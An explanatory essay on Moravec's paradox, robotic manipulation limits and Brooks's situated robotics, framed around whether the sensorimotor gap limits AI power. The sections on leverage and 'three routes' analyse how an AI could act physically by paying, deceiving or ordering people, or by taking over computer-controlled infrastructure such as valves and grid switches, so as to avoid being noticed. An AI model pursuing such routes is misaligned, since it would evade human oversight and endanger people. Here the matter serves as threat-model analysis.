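# Moravec's paradox, situated robotics and the physical limits on AI power

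## What is Moravec's paradox, and why might it limit an AI's power?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard, such as chess and logic, were easier to automate than perception and movement, which people manage without apparent effort. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers have repeated the remark ever since, often as settled fact. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes it in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, complaining that nobody has tested it.

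Moravec's paradox is a result that surprised researchers, rather than a logical contradiction. Many early researchers saw chess as a sign of intelligence and thought little of walking, so they expected that a machine good at chess would easily learn other skills such as walking, which turned out to be wrong.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had already been surprised by the same thing. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert tried to get a robot to build with children's blocks at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Minsky (1986) describes the project in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. They gave the robot a mechanical hand with touch sensors and connected a television camera to the computer. The programs for finding the edges of the blocks worked badly, so they wrote more programs that used the fingers to check whether things were where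 the camera placed them. They needed others to steer the hand around obstacles, plan the steps, and verify that each step had worked. Even keeping the robot from taking blocks out of the tower to build it higher was a separate problem. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. Minsky came to think that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard, and that people miss this because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

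The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the paradox in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems that are hard for computers were recognizing a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Computers now recognize faces and answer questions well.

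Some versions of the claim are weaker than Pinker's. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says only that a task's difficulty for people correlates weakly, at best, with its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't pick out each cat in a photograph as well as a person does until the 2010s. Moravec himself thought in terms of a sliding scale. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a human being at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and control. People disagree about why the scale runs that way and whether it holds for tasks that nobody thought to put on it.

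### A robot at the chessboard

Chess involves both kinds of task. Narayanan writes in *AI as Normal Technology* that, for a robot built to defeat grandmasters, working out the moves is easier than making them on the board. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, notes that the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s needed a person to move the pieces. Some twenty years later AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, needed the same help.

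Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, measured how hard the physical half of chess still is. They reduced the game to a single king on an otherwise empty board and an instruction such as "Move the king from e4 to a5". Their robot was a cheap 3D-printed arm with five joints and a gripper. They controlled it with an adapted vision-language-action model, a large model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The model served as what roboticists call a *policy*, the function that chooses a robot's next action from what it observes. It received two camera views, the positions of the joints, the instruction and a label for the current stage of the move. It then output a sequence of fifty target positions for the joints, at fifteen a second. The arm carried out ten of them before the policy computed a new sequence from fresh images.

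A grasp a few millimetres off the king's axis toppled it, and the arm's printed parts bent by up to 2 cm under load, so the arm could not find a square without visual feedback. Of the ten policies that Kripner and Straka tested in full, the best moved the king correctly in 18 of 25 attempts. They had trained it on 10,000 simulated demonstrations and 128 real ones. A policy trained on the same real demonstrations but no simulated ones succeeded in 2 of 25 attempts.

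Twenty-five attempts is a small sample, and a better arm might well do better. But one of the researchers had recorded the real demonstrations by *teleoperation* (controlling the same arm from a distance), and 259 of those 261 moves succeeded. The motors and gripper were evidently capable of the task, and the policy fell short in perceiving the scene and steering the arm.

Engineers have been building machines that play chess on a physical board since at least 2003, and *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021) cites several. Their builders can choose the board, the pieces and the camera position. Picking up a piece from any set, in any room and any light, is much harder, and Kripner and Straka did not attempt it either. Their camera was fixed above one wooden board.

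### Skill, bodies and leverage

The arm lacked *sensorimotor* skill, which joins sensing to movement so that each keeps correcting the other. Robots do worst at *manipulation*, the part of this skill that involves grasping, moving and altering objects. In *Physical Learning for Robotics*, Posa (2025) judges that robots cannot match even a toddler's dexterity, and he uses "Moravec's paradox" to mean the widening gap between abstract AI and machines with bodies. It is clearer to name the gap separately, because Moravec's paradox is an observation about what engineers found easy to automate, and it would remain true even if the gap closed. The *sensorimotor gap* is the shortfall, at any given date, between what AI systems can do by computation and what they can do by sensing and moving in the physical world.

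An *actuator* is anything that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor or a valve. By extension, a person following instructions is also an actuator, like the person who moved the pieces for the chess computer. A system is *embodied* if it has a physical body through which it senses and acts on the world. It is *situated* if it acts in and responds to a live environment, whereas a classic chess program works from a description of one. Software that trades shares on live prices is situated but not embodied, while a welding arm that repeats a stored path has a body but barely responds to its surroundings. Pinker warned readers not to be fooled by the arms in car advertisements, which never had to see, hold or place an object. Rodney Brooks and other roboticists of the 1980s based a critique of AI on embodiment and situatedness.

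*Physical leverage* is the ability to bring about chosen changes in the physical world by any means, including through the actions of others.

### From the paradox to a limit on power

Pinker raised the paradox in answer to an old fear, that people's programmed creations "might outsmart them, overpower them, or put them out of work". He thought most fears of automation misplaced. Stock analysts and petrochemical engineers had reason to worry, but gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure for decades to come. That was a forecast about jobs. Extended to power, the reasoning goes like this:

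1. Lasting power requires the ability to change the physical world.
2. Changing the physical world requires sensorimotor skill.
3. AI systems lack sensorimotor skill and will gain it slowly.
4. Therefore the power of AI systems is limited.

It is reasonable to think that an AI needs physical work done to keep its power, because it runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected that even if computing soon automated most informational work, it would leave untouched a larger number of essential physical tasks, including construction, protection, repair, cleaning and transport. An AI could sway an election or empty a bank without touching an object, but it would not last long if it could get none of these tasks done.

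It is also fairly safe to say that AI systems lack the skill today, at least in a general, reliable form. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots that can do a backflip still struggle with stairs or a glass of water. Physical Intelligence tested its model on household tasks that included opening a self-closing door, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The company reported that after further training on each task, the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average.

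"Slowly" is another matter. It is a forecast, and forecasts about robots have missed in both directions. In 2000 Moravec thought that the first broadly competent robots, programmable for almost any simple chore, might arrive by 2010. They did not. On the other side is Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges. He picked tasks that he thought would force robot builders beyond simple grippers and cameras without a sense of touch, then saw robots do almost all of them within three months. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such simple equipment could do. (Doing a task once is of course easier than doing it every time.)

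In an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan uses the term "false comfort" for the habit of worrying less about robots because robotics is hard. He points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013, after which people stopped mentioning it. So several decades of slow progress are some evidence, but not strong evidence, that the next decade will be slow too.

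The more serious problem is an ambiguity in the claim that changing the physical world requires sensorimotor skill. If it means only that someone or something involved must be able to see and handle objects, it is close to obviously true, but nothing follows about the AI, because the skill might belong to someone else. If it means that the AI itself must have the skill, the conclusion follows, but the claim is false. The chess match refutes it, since the computer had no hand and the pieces still went where it had computed that they should go. The argument seems convincing only if one accepts the premise in the first sense and draws the conclusion from the second.

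The chess match, however, shows only that a machine's output can take effect through a person's skill. The person at the board had agreed to be there, could see what every move was for, and could have left. The match doesn't show how much human skill an AI could use, for what purposes, or whether people would keep helping once they disliked the result.

### Three routes from computation to physical effect

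An AI's output can reach the physical world through robots, through people, or through machines already under computer control.

The sensorimotor gap gets directly in an AI's way only when it uses robots, because its own policy then has to do the seeing and handling. An AI could instead pay, persuade, deceive or order a person to move an object, since people have had the necessary skill since early childhood. The obstacles are then money, consent and the chance that somebody notices. An AI could also use machines already under computer control, which include pumps, valves, power grid switches and much of a modern factory. Opening such a valve takes a signal rather than dexterity, because engineers did the difficult physical work when they installed it. The obstacles here are getting access and the limited range of things each machine can do.

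The routes mix in practice. When one of the Prague researchers steered the robot arm by hand, the machine's movements relied on a person's skill. Factories have also avoided the need for skilled robots by changing the building. Most of the automatic vehicles that Moravec described in 2000 followed signal-emitting wires under the floor. Installing the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which made sense only in large factories whose layout rarely changed, but a vehicle following them could haul materials all day with very little ability to perceive its surroundings.

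### Prevent, delay or depend

The argument's conclusion that an AI's power is "limited" can mean at least three things, and people who agree that robots are clumsy may still disagree about which of them follows.

The strongest version of the argument is that the gap between AI's reasoning and its physical skills prevents AI systems from holding lasting power. For that to be true, robots would have to stay clumsy permanently, and AI systems would have to be unable to compensate by hiring people or using existing machines. Neither Moravec nor Pinker went that far. Pinker predicted only that cooks' jobs would be secure for decades.

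A milder reading is that the gap *delays* such power until robots are good enough. Moravec estimated that the computers of 1999 were about a million times less powerful than a human brain, a gap of about twenty doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled roughly every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, so closing the gap would take thirty years at the slower pace or twenty at the faster. His own estimate was two or three decades, which meant somewhere between 2020 and 2030. He called the extrapolation risky, and it covered only when the hardware would suffice, which doesn't guarantee that robots would have the necessary skills. The gap also delays an AI's power only if people and existing machines can't supply enough physical leverage in the meantime.

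On the weakest reading, the gap only makes an AI's power depend on people. The AI can get physical things done now, but many of them require people, who can refuse, charge more, or call the police. Moravec's remark that the essential physical tasks "will remain in human hands" fits this reading. He evidently held it together with the previous one, expecting machines to depend on people for a few decades and much less after that. It is hard to say in general how tightly this dependence limits an AI, since every employer depends on employees and many employers are still powerful. Much depends on whether the people doing the work know what it is for, and whether enough of them could stop at the same time.

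## Why was reasoning easier to automate than perception and movement, and does the pattern hold?

An AI would need people for skilled physical work only for as long as robots stay clumsy, so the cause of the clumsiness matters. Money and time will remove a cause like slow computers, but the dependence could last much longer if seeing and grasping are inherently hard. Researchers have mostly favored one of four explanations: the evolutionary age of perception and movement, people's inability to explain how they do them, a shortage of computing power, and a shortage of training data. Narayanan thinks nobody has shown that the pattern they are trying to explain exists.

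### Evolutionary age

Moravec gave the evolutionary explanation in a passage of *Mind Children* that AI as Normal Technology quotes. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world, while abstract thought is a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had long enough to make nearly everyone superb at seeing and walking, but almost no time to improve our algebra. People are therefore bad at algebra, and a machine doesn't need to be very good to beat them.

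Rodney Brooks made a similar argument from evolutionary history. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Vertebrates have therefore been finding their way around for over 100,000 times as long as people have been writing. Brooks inferred that reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to its surroundings.

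However, the age of a skill is a poor guide to when machines acquired it. Vision is roughly as old as the vertebrates, and computers became good at recognizing objects around 2012. Language evolved much later, so it should have been easier to automate, but computers still handled it badly for years after that. The mismatch also appears within movement. Animals swam and walked for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands, but robots are now much better at moving around than at handling objects. In *Marketing's Paradox*, a newsletter article from the robotics trade association A3, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the mobility of humanoid robots "really, really good" and their dexterity "still really far behind".

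One problem with the idea that the brain inherits a billion years of experience is the size of the genome. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pointed out that the few billion bits in a person's genome are far too few to specify every connection among about 100 billion neurons. He thought the brain starts out as largely regular structure, which learning then trims into particular skills. If he was right, evolution passed down mostly a good way of learning to see and move, and an engineer might find another way of learning that works without repeating a billion years of evolution.

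Narayanan calls the evolutionary story "highly dubious" for a different reason. He writes in AI as Normal Technology that reasoning may be recent, but it builds on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning that a machine could learn without them. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only in narrow domains with complete rules and broke down elsewhere.

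One part of the explanation does hold up, which is that we judge machines by how well people do the same task. Almost everyone walks well, but hardly anyone plays chess well. A robot that staggers will therefore look like more of a failure than a program that plays chess like a weak club player, even if the two were equally hard to build.

### Skills that nobody can describe

Minsky's remark that people are least aware of what their minds do best suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on evolution. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Know-how that people can't fully put into words is called *tacit knowledge*. For instance, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

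People's inability to explain how they perceive things was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write out every step by hand. Anyone who can do long division can list its steps, but nobody could do the same for telling a cat from a dog.

If that was the obstacle, it should shrink once programs can learn from examples, and it did. Moravec traced this change in software that reads printed text. The good programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. As computers became about ten times faster, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Speech recognition changed similarly. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could recognize several thousand words from speakers it had not been trained on. It had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

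Chess fits this explanation badly. A grandmaster can't say exactly how a good move comes to mind, and Moravec described the mental steps behind good chess as "complex and hidden". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves rather than trying to reproduce those steps. It examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead fourteen turns on average, counting each player's turn separately. IBM could do without a grandmaster's tacit knowledge because the rules of chess are short and complete, so a computer can try out millions of moves without touching a board, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for what can happen in a kitchen.

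### The computing power of a retina

In his 1998 paper, Moravec put most of the blame on slow computers. To work out how slow they were, he looked for a part of the nervous system whose job engineers had already programmed computers to do, and chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the whole retina gets through about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec could then calculate as follows:

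- One image takes 1 million detections × 100 instructions, or 100 million instructions.
- Ten images a second take 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

From 1960 to 1990, the computers in AI laboratories ran at about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of the retina's processing speed. Such a machine would have needed nearly 17 minutes to do what the retina does in a second, and it would have produced only a set of edges, without identifying the objects they belonged to. But Moravec put a person's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, so the same machine could far outperform people at arithmetic while falling far short of them at vision.

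His record of robot vision fits this. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. Finding objects in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and he expected that a useful speed would require about 10,000 MIPS.

The computers in AI laboratories got no faster for thirty years, while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. AI researchers had modest budgets and more and more groups to equip, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. About 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $10,000 by the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990. Chess programmers had better hardware because a winning chess computer was excellent advertising, so IBM, Cray, Intel and others lent them their best machines. On chess positions, Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, at a time when an ordinary robotics researcher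 had about 500 MIPS. Unequal budgets therefore explain some of the contrast between brilliant chess programs and clumsy robots.

The estimate for the whole brain is much less reliable than the one for the retina. Moravec multiplied the retina figure by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. If he had used the neuron counts from the same paper, the brain would be only 1,000 times the retina and the answer a hundred times lower. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a first-person account of his forecasts, describes an earlier estimate that did scale by neurons and came to 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the 1998 figure. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about 10^16 operations a second in 1999, a hundred times above Moravec. As a check, Moravec noted that Deep Blue roughly matched Kasparov with one-thirtieth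 of the computing power he had estimated for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check is weak evidence for his estimate.

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, ten times his figure. A graphics card for gamers from the same year came close to 10^14 and cost about $1,600. An instruction in 1998 and an operation on a modern chip are not quite the same thing, but his estimate was never precise enough for the difference to matter. Moravec also thought that a brain held the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, while one H100 holds 80,000. AI companies get more memory by connecting thousands of chips. Ten H100s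 would be enough to reach Kurzweil's figure for speed.

The hardware arrived about when Moravec predicted, but robots did not gain human dexterity with it. A shortage of computing power explains very well why robots could barely see in 1980. It does much less to explain why, as Goldberg told A3 in the autumn of 2025, nobody ever sees a robot button a shirt.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025) thinks that robots mainly lack data. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* compares robots' training data with that of large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train one of those models. As a rough check, someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is about the scale of the text collections that AI companies use.

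A robot can't learn movement from text and pictures alone. It needs video and the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet has almost none of that. People can create this data by teleoperating robots, but the largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, compared with the equivalent of 100,000 years for ChatGPT. At the current rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

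He doesn't expect to wait that long. The figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because it assumes that the rate of collection never rises. If the amount collected each year doubled, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year. A fleet of 100,000 robots recording day and night would collect that much in one year. The comparison also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, which nobody knows. A toddler learns to handle objects from a couple of years of experience, so at least one way of learning needs far less data.

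Researchers hope to narrow the gap with simulation, internet video and robots already at work. Goldberg says that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is unreliable for manipulation. Whether a gripper holds an object depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points of contact, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This would account for much of the contrast in Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). Goldberg may be too hard on simulation, though, since simulated demonstrations accounted for most of the success of Kripner and Straka's chess arm at a manipulation task, although that was only one low-cost arm moving one piece.

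YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, and a lot of it shows people cooking, folding laundry and stacking cups. But a flat video doesn't record exactly where the fingers went in three dimensions or how hard they pressed. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to work out how to recover precise finger movements from video in the foreseeable future.

Goldberg has more faith in robots that already do commercial work, such as robotaxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, 22 times as much as the largest teleoperated dataset in his comparison. But the data covers only package sorting, so it won't teach a robot to peel an orange. Goldberg plans to use such machines to learn related skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. He also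 plans to combine learning with older engineering methods so that the robots are reliable enough for customers to keep using them.

Few people in this dispute deny that data will help. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are among those who believe that the approach behind chatbots will give humanoid robots the skills of surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Goldberg agrees that this approach will eventually produce general-purpose robots but thinks it will take longer. In a January 2026 interview, published as *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still described a severe shortage of data.

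Of the four explanations, the availability of training data best accounts for the order of recent advances. A chess program can generate as much data as its developers want by playing itself, language models learned from text on the internet, and robots can practise walking in simulation. Manipulation has no comparable source of data and is the skill furthest behind. Data explains less about the 1970s, when most AI programs didn't learn from examples. Slow computers and the difficulty of writing down tacit knowledge better explain that period.

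### The tasks that nobody counts

All of this assumes that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology that testing this would require measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. Nobody has done this. He thinks the pattern comes from the tasks AI researchers find interesting.

Researchers care about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, because people show that the skill is possible. They also care about tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, because automating them makes money. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and they spend little time on tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered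 script.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind, but people remember only 10 that are easy for both humans and machines and 10 that are hard for both.

| Kind of task | Example | All tasks | Tasks people remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, easy for AI | Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 10 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | Soccer | 100 | 100 |
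| Hard for people, easy for AI | Searching the web | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, hard for AI | Predicting hit songs | 100 | 10 |
| Correlation between the two difficulties | | 0 | −0.82 |

To calculate the correlation, each task is scored 0 if it is easy and 1 if it is hard, once for people and once for AI. The correlation is the product of the two counts where people and AI agree, minus the product of the two counts where they differ, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals (easy for people, hard for people, easy for AI, hard for AI). For all 400 tasks, the two products are equal, so the correlation is 0. For the remembered tasks, each total is 110, so the correlation is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82. Of the 220 remembered tasks, 200 fit Moravec's paradox, even though in the full set, knowing whether a task is hard for people doesn't help predict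 whether it is hard for AI.

This shows that selection alone could create the pattern, but not that it did, because the equal numbers are invented. It's unclear what the true numbers would even be, since anyone can make up endless easy tasks by changing a detail. A fair test would need a principled list of tasks, such as everything that people currently do for pay, and the result might depend on the list.

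Despite this objection, Moravec's observation still holds for the cases he compared. Selective memory could explain why people generalized it to all tasks, but not why programs that beat adults at checkers couldn't cross a room. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* settles on a weaker version, much like Erdil's, which seems about right. It argues that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are "just not particularly aligned", so a task that is easy for a person may be easy or hard for a machine.

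### What Newell called a myth

Critics of the paradox sometimes cite Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs. In a history of the field's disputes, Newell (1983) called a very similar idea a "myth". He was describing a split between two groups of researchers from about 1955 to 1965, and he can't have been answering *Mind Children*, which appeared five years after his history.

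One group of researchers worked on pattern recognition, such as reading letters or understanding speech, and usually built systems that learned. The other group, which kept the name of AI, wrote programs that played games, proved theorems and solved puzzles. The AI group saw recognition as intellectually shallow compared with problem-solving. Newell wrote that precisely because of this, a myth grew up that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very hard. According to the myth, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on.

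Newell was explaining how a belief arose from a quarrel over whose work mattered, and he belonged to the problem-solving side. He gives no measurements in the passage and doesn't argue that recognition was easy. His remark is therefore weak evidence against the paradox, but it does support Narayanan's suspicion that researchers' interests shaped it. Elsewhere in the chapter, Newell gives some reason to doubt the other half of the belief, that reasoning was easy. He reports that in the early 1970s general theorem-proving programs could handle only trivial problems, and real mathematics seemed as far off as ever.

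### Closed domains, mathematics and research

Narayanan also argues that reasoning was easy for machines only in closed domains, where the rules are complete and a program can tell at once whether it has succeeded. In chess, the standard example, a program can play millions of games and learn from every result, but it can't learn to write legal arguments this way because no automatic judge of them exists. AI as Normal Technology adds that medical reasoning may be limited by what anyone knows about medicine. Narayanan says IBM's Watson excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings.

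Mathematics is a good test of Narayanan's claim. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence mentioned in passing that language models solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Those problems require far more invention than a chess move, and the solver has no short list of legal moves to choose from. If "closed domain" means something like a board game, the claim is too narrow.

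But mathematics shares the feature of chess that he emphasizes most, since a proof is either valid or not and a computer can check one written out formally. Moravec recounts that in 1996 a program called EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. Further success in mathematics would therefore not show that machines reason well where nobody can check the answer.

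Research outside mathematics is a better test. Narayanan had written by early 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in law or science was "still very much unsolved", though he conceded that a breakthrough might prove him wrong at any time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* lists tasks from one researcher's job, with the researcher's odds that an AI would complete each well enough for the researcher to want to use the result. One task was to rebuild an interactive web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. For at least one of the tasks, the researcher put the odds at 50% by mid-2028. These are one person's guesses, but the job consists of open-ended work that can't simply be marked right or wrong, and the disagreement is about that kind of work.

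If AI becomes good at open-ended research while robots still can't button a shirt, Moravec's contrast between reasoning and physical skill will look better than Narayanan allows. If research and manipulation both turn out to be slow to automate, the difficulty of automating a task will have depended mainly on whether reliable feedback is easy to get, and little on whether the task requires a body.

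### How vision fell

The best reason not to treat the paradox as permanent is the sudden improvement in computer vision that Narayanan points to. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

According to AI as Normal Technology, researchers had largely established the science behind deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. The breakthrough in computer vision came only after people thought of running these networks on graphics chips. It also needed data, and ImageNet supplied over a million labelled photographs. Anyone who had predicted the future of computer vision from how long ago sight evolved would have been badly wrong.

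Robotic manipulation may be harder to automate than image recognition was. Labelling a photograph involves no physical contact, so a mistake doesn't break anything. The photographs also already existed, whereas people have to produce robot data one movement at a time. Still, companies can spend money on producing more data, as they did on computing power when that was scarce.

### What the paradox can predict

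Moravec turned his observation into a forecast by picturing human abilities as a landscape being flooded by computers. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2048. He was right that computers would master arithmetic long before the abilities on the peaks, but progress on those abilities has been uneven. Chatbots hold fluent conversations and robots do backflips, while most human hand-eye coordination is still beyond machines.

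The paradox therefore isn't much use for predicting the order in which tasks will be automated. Narayanan points out that, read literally, it implies machines will automate scientific research before folding clothes. Yet in 2025 Goldberg told A3 that companies' robots could already fold towels, while tying shoes and peeling oranges were still too subtle for them. All three tasks are easy for people, so the paradox gives no basis for ranking them. It also gives no dates, and nobody could have used it to predict what happened in 2012.

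Moravec's paradox is useful as a warning against judging machines by human standards. A person who can do a backflip can climb stairs, and a person who can win a mathematics medal can hold a pencil, but a machine may have the skill people find harder and lack the easier one. Whether a task will soon become easier for a robot depends more on practical details than on how hard people find it. These include whether engineers can simulate the task accurately, whether recordings of it exist, and how serious a small mistake would be.

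The sensorimotor gap therefore remains a limit, but it could shrink quickly for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Even a sudden breakthrough in robots' skill would take time to spread, because people would have to build the robots and reorganize work around them. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of electric power, which took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

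## What did the situated roboticists argue, and how has their case fared?

Researchers have blamed slow computers and scarce data for clumsy robots. From about 1984, Rodney Brooks at MIT and several others argued that engineers were also organizing robots badly. The standard robot of the time worked out a plan before it moved, whereas Brooks and his allies wanted robots that responded to their surroundings from moment to moment. They built such robots without a central planner, using parallel routines that each linked sensing to action. This approach is called *behaviour-based robotics*.

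If the situated roboticists were right, part of the sensorimotor gap was a design mistake that engineers could correct without waiting for better chips. Brooks also made a bolder claim, that a system has to be grounded in the physical world to be intelligent at all. If that is true, an AI without a body would be unable to handle objects, and its reasoning would be defective too.

### Robots that planned before they moved

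In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks named the older design *sense-model-plan-act*. Sensors feed a model of the world, a planner computes a sequence of steps from that model alone, and motors carry out the steps.

The best-known example was Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Brooks explains how it worked in *New Approaches to Robotics*. Someone typed a goal on a teletype, such as pushing a block to a particular place. A television camera on the robot sent images to a separate computer, which turned them into statements in formal logic and added them to its description of the rooms. STRIPS, the planner that Moravec admired, then searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. Other programs broke each action into small movements and used a bump sensor and measurements of the distance travelled to keep the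 robot on course.

Shakey depended heavily on its specially prepared rooms. They were bare except for large blocks and wedges, so the logic had to describe only a few kinds of object. The researchers had painted the faces of each block different colours, which made its edges easy to find in an image. Dark rubber baseboards separated the walls from the pale floor, so the robot could pick out a corner of the room and use it to correct its estimate of its position. About twenty years later, Brooks wrote that no mobile robot had yet matched all of Shakey's abilities in a more general setting, such as an office.

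Almost nothing in those rooms moved except the robot. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly shifted a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey never saw the block move, and noticed the change later only if it affected the current task. Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, had trouble with even slower changes. Shadows moved with the sun and confused the program that estimated the Cart's position.

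These robots were also slow, although they used the most powerful computers available. One cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting often took one to five minutes, or longer. Most of the computing time went on perception and building the model. Planning, the part that looked most like thought, took relatively little, so Moravec's paradox was visible within a single machine.

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) points out two problems with planning besides speed. The world may change while the robot is still planning, which makes the plan useless. A step may also go wrong, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps in a situation they don't fit. Erann Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls one result "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button.

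### The work that researchers had already done

Brooks explained these failures in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), a paper he had written in 1987. He thought researchers were doing the difficult part of intelligence themselves, before their programs started. A later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his example of a chair. An AI program might contain the facts that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on one. It could then work out that someone might stand on a chair to reach a high shelf. But a researcher had already decided which facts about chairs mattered, and the program never had to find a chair in a cluttered room. Brooks complained that this left "little for the AI programs to do but search".

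Other researchers hoped to solve this by dividing the labour. Specialists in computer vision would describe the scene, AI programs would reason about it, and roboticists would turn the conclusions into movement. Brooks replied in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the right description depends on the task. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey must reach some hanging bananas, and the program receives a description of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That is enough for stacking boxes, but deciding whether the bananas were rotten would require different information.

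Researchers had also assumed they could solve the problem for rooms where nothing moves and then extend the solution to busier places. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of the early robots this way.

He proposed doing without the complete description. "The world is its own best model", he wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot should find the door by looking for it. This replaces the hard problem of keeping a model accurate with the problem of sensing the right thing often enough.

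Brooks rejected the complete, objective model of the world that traditional planners relied on, along with explicit representations of goals. Readers often thought he was banning every kind of internal representation, but in 1991 he called this criticism invalid and said that a robot could contain partial models of the world.

### Allen, layer by layer

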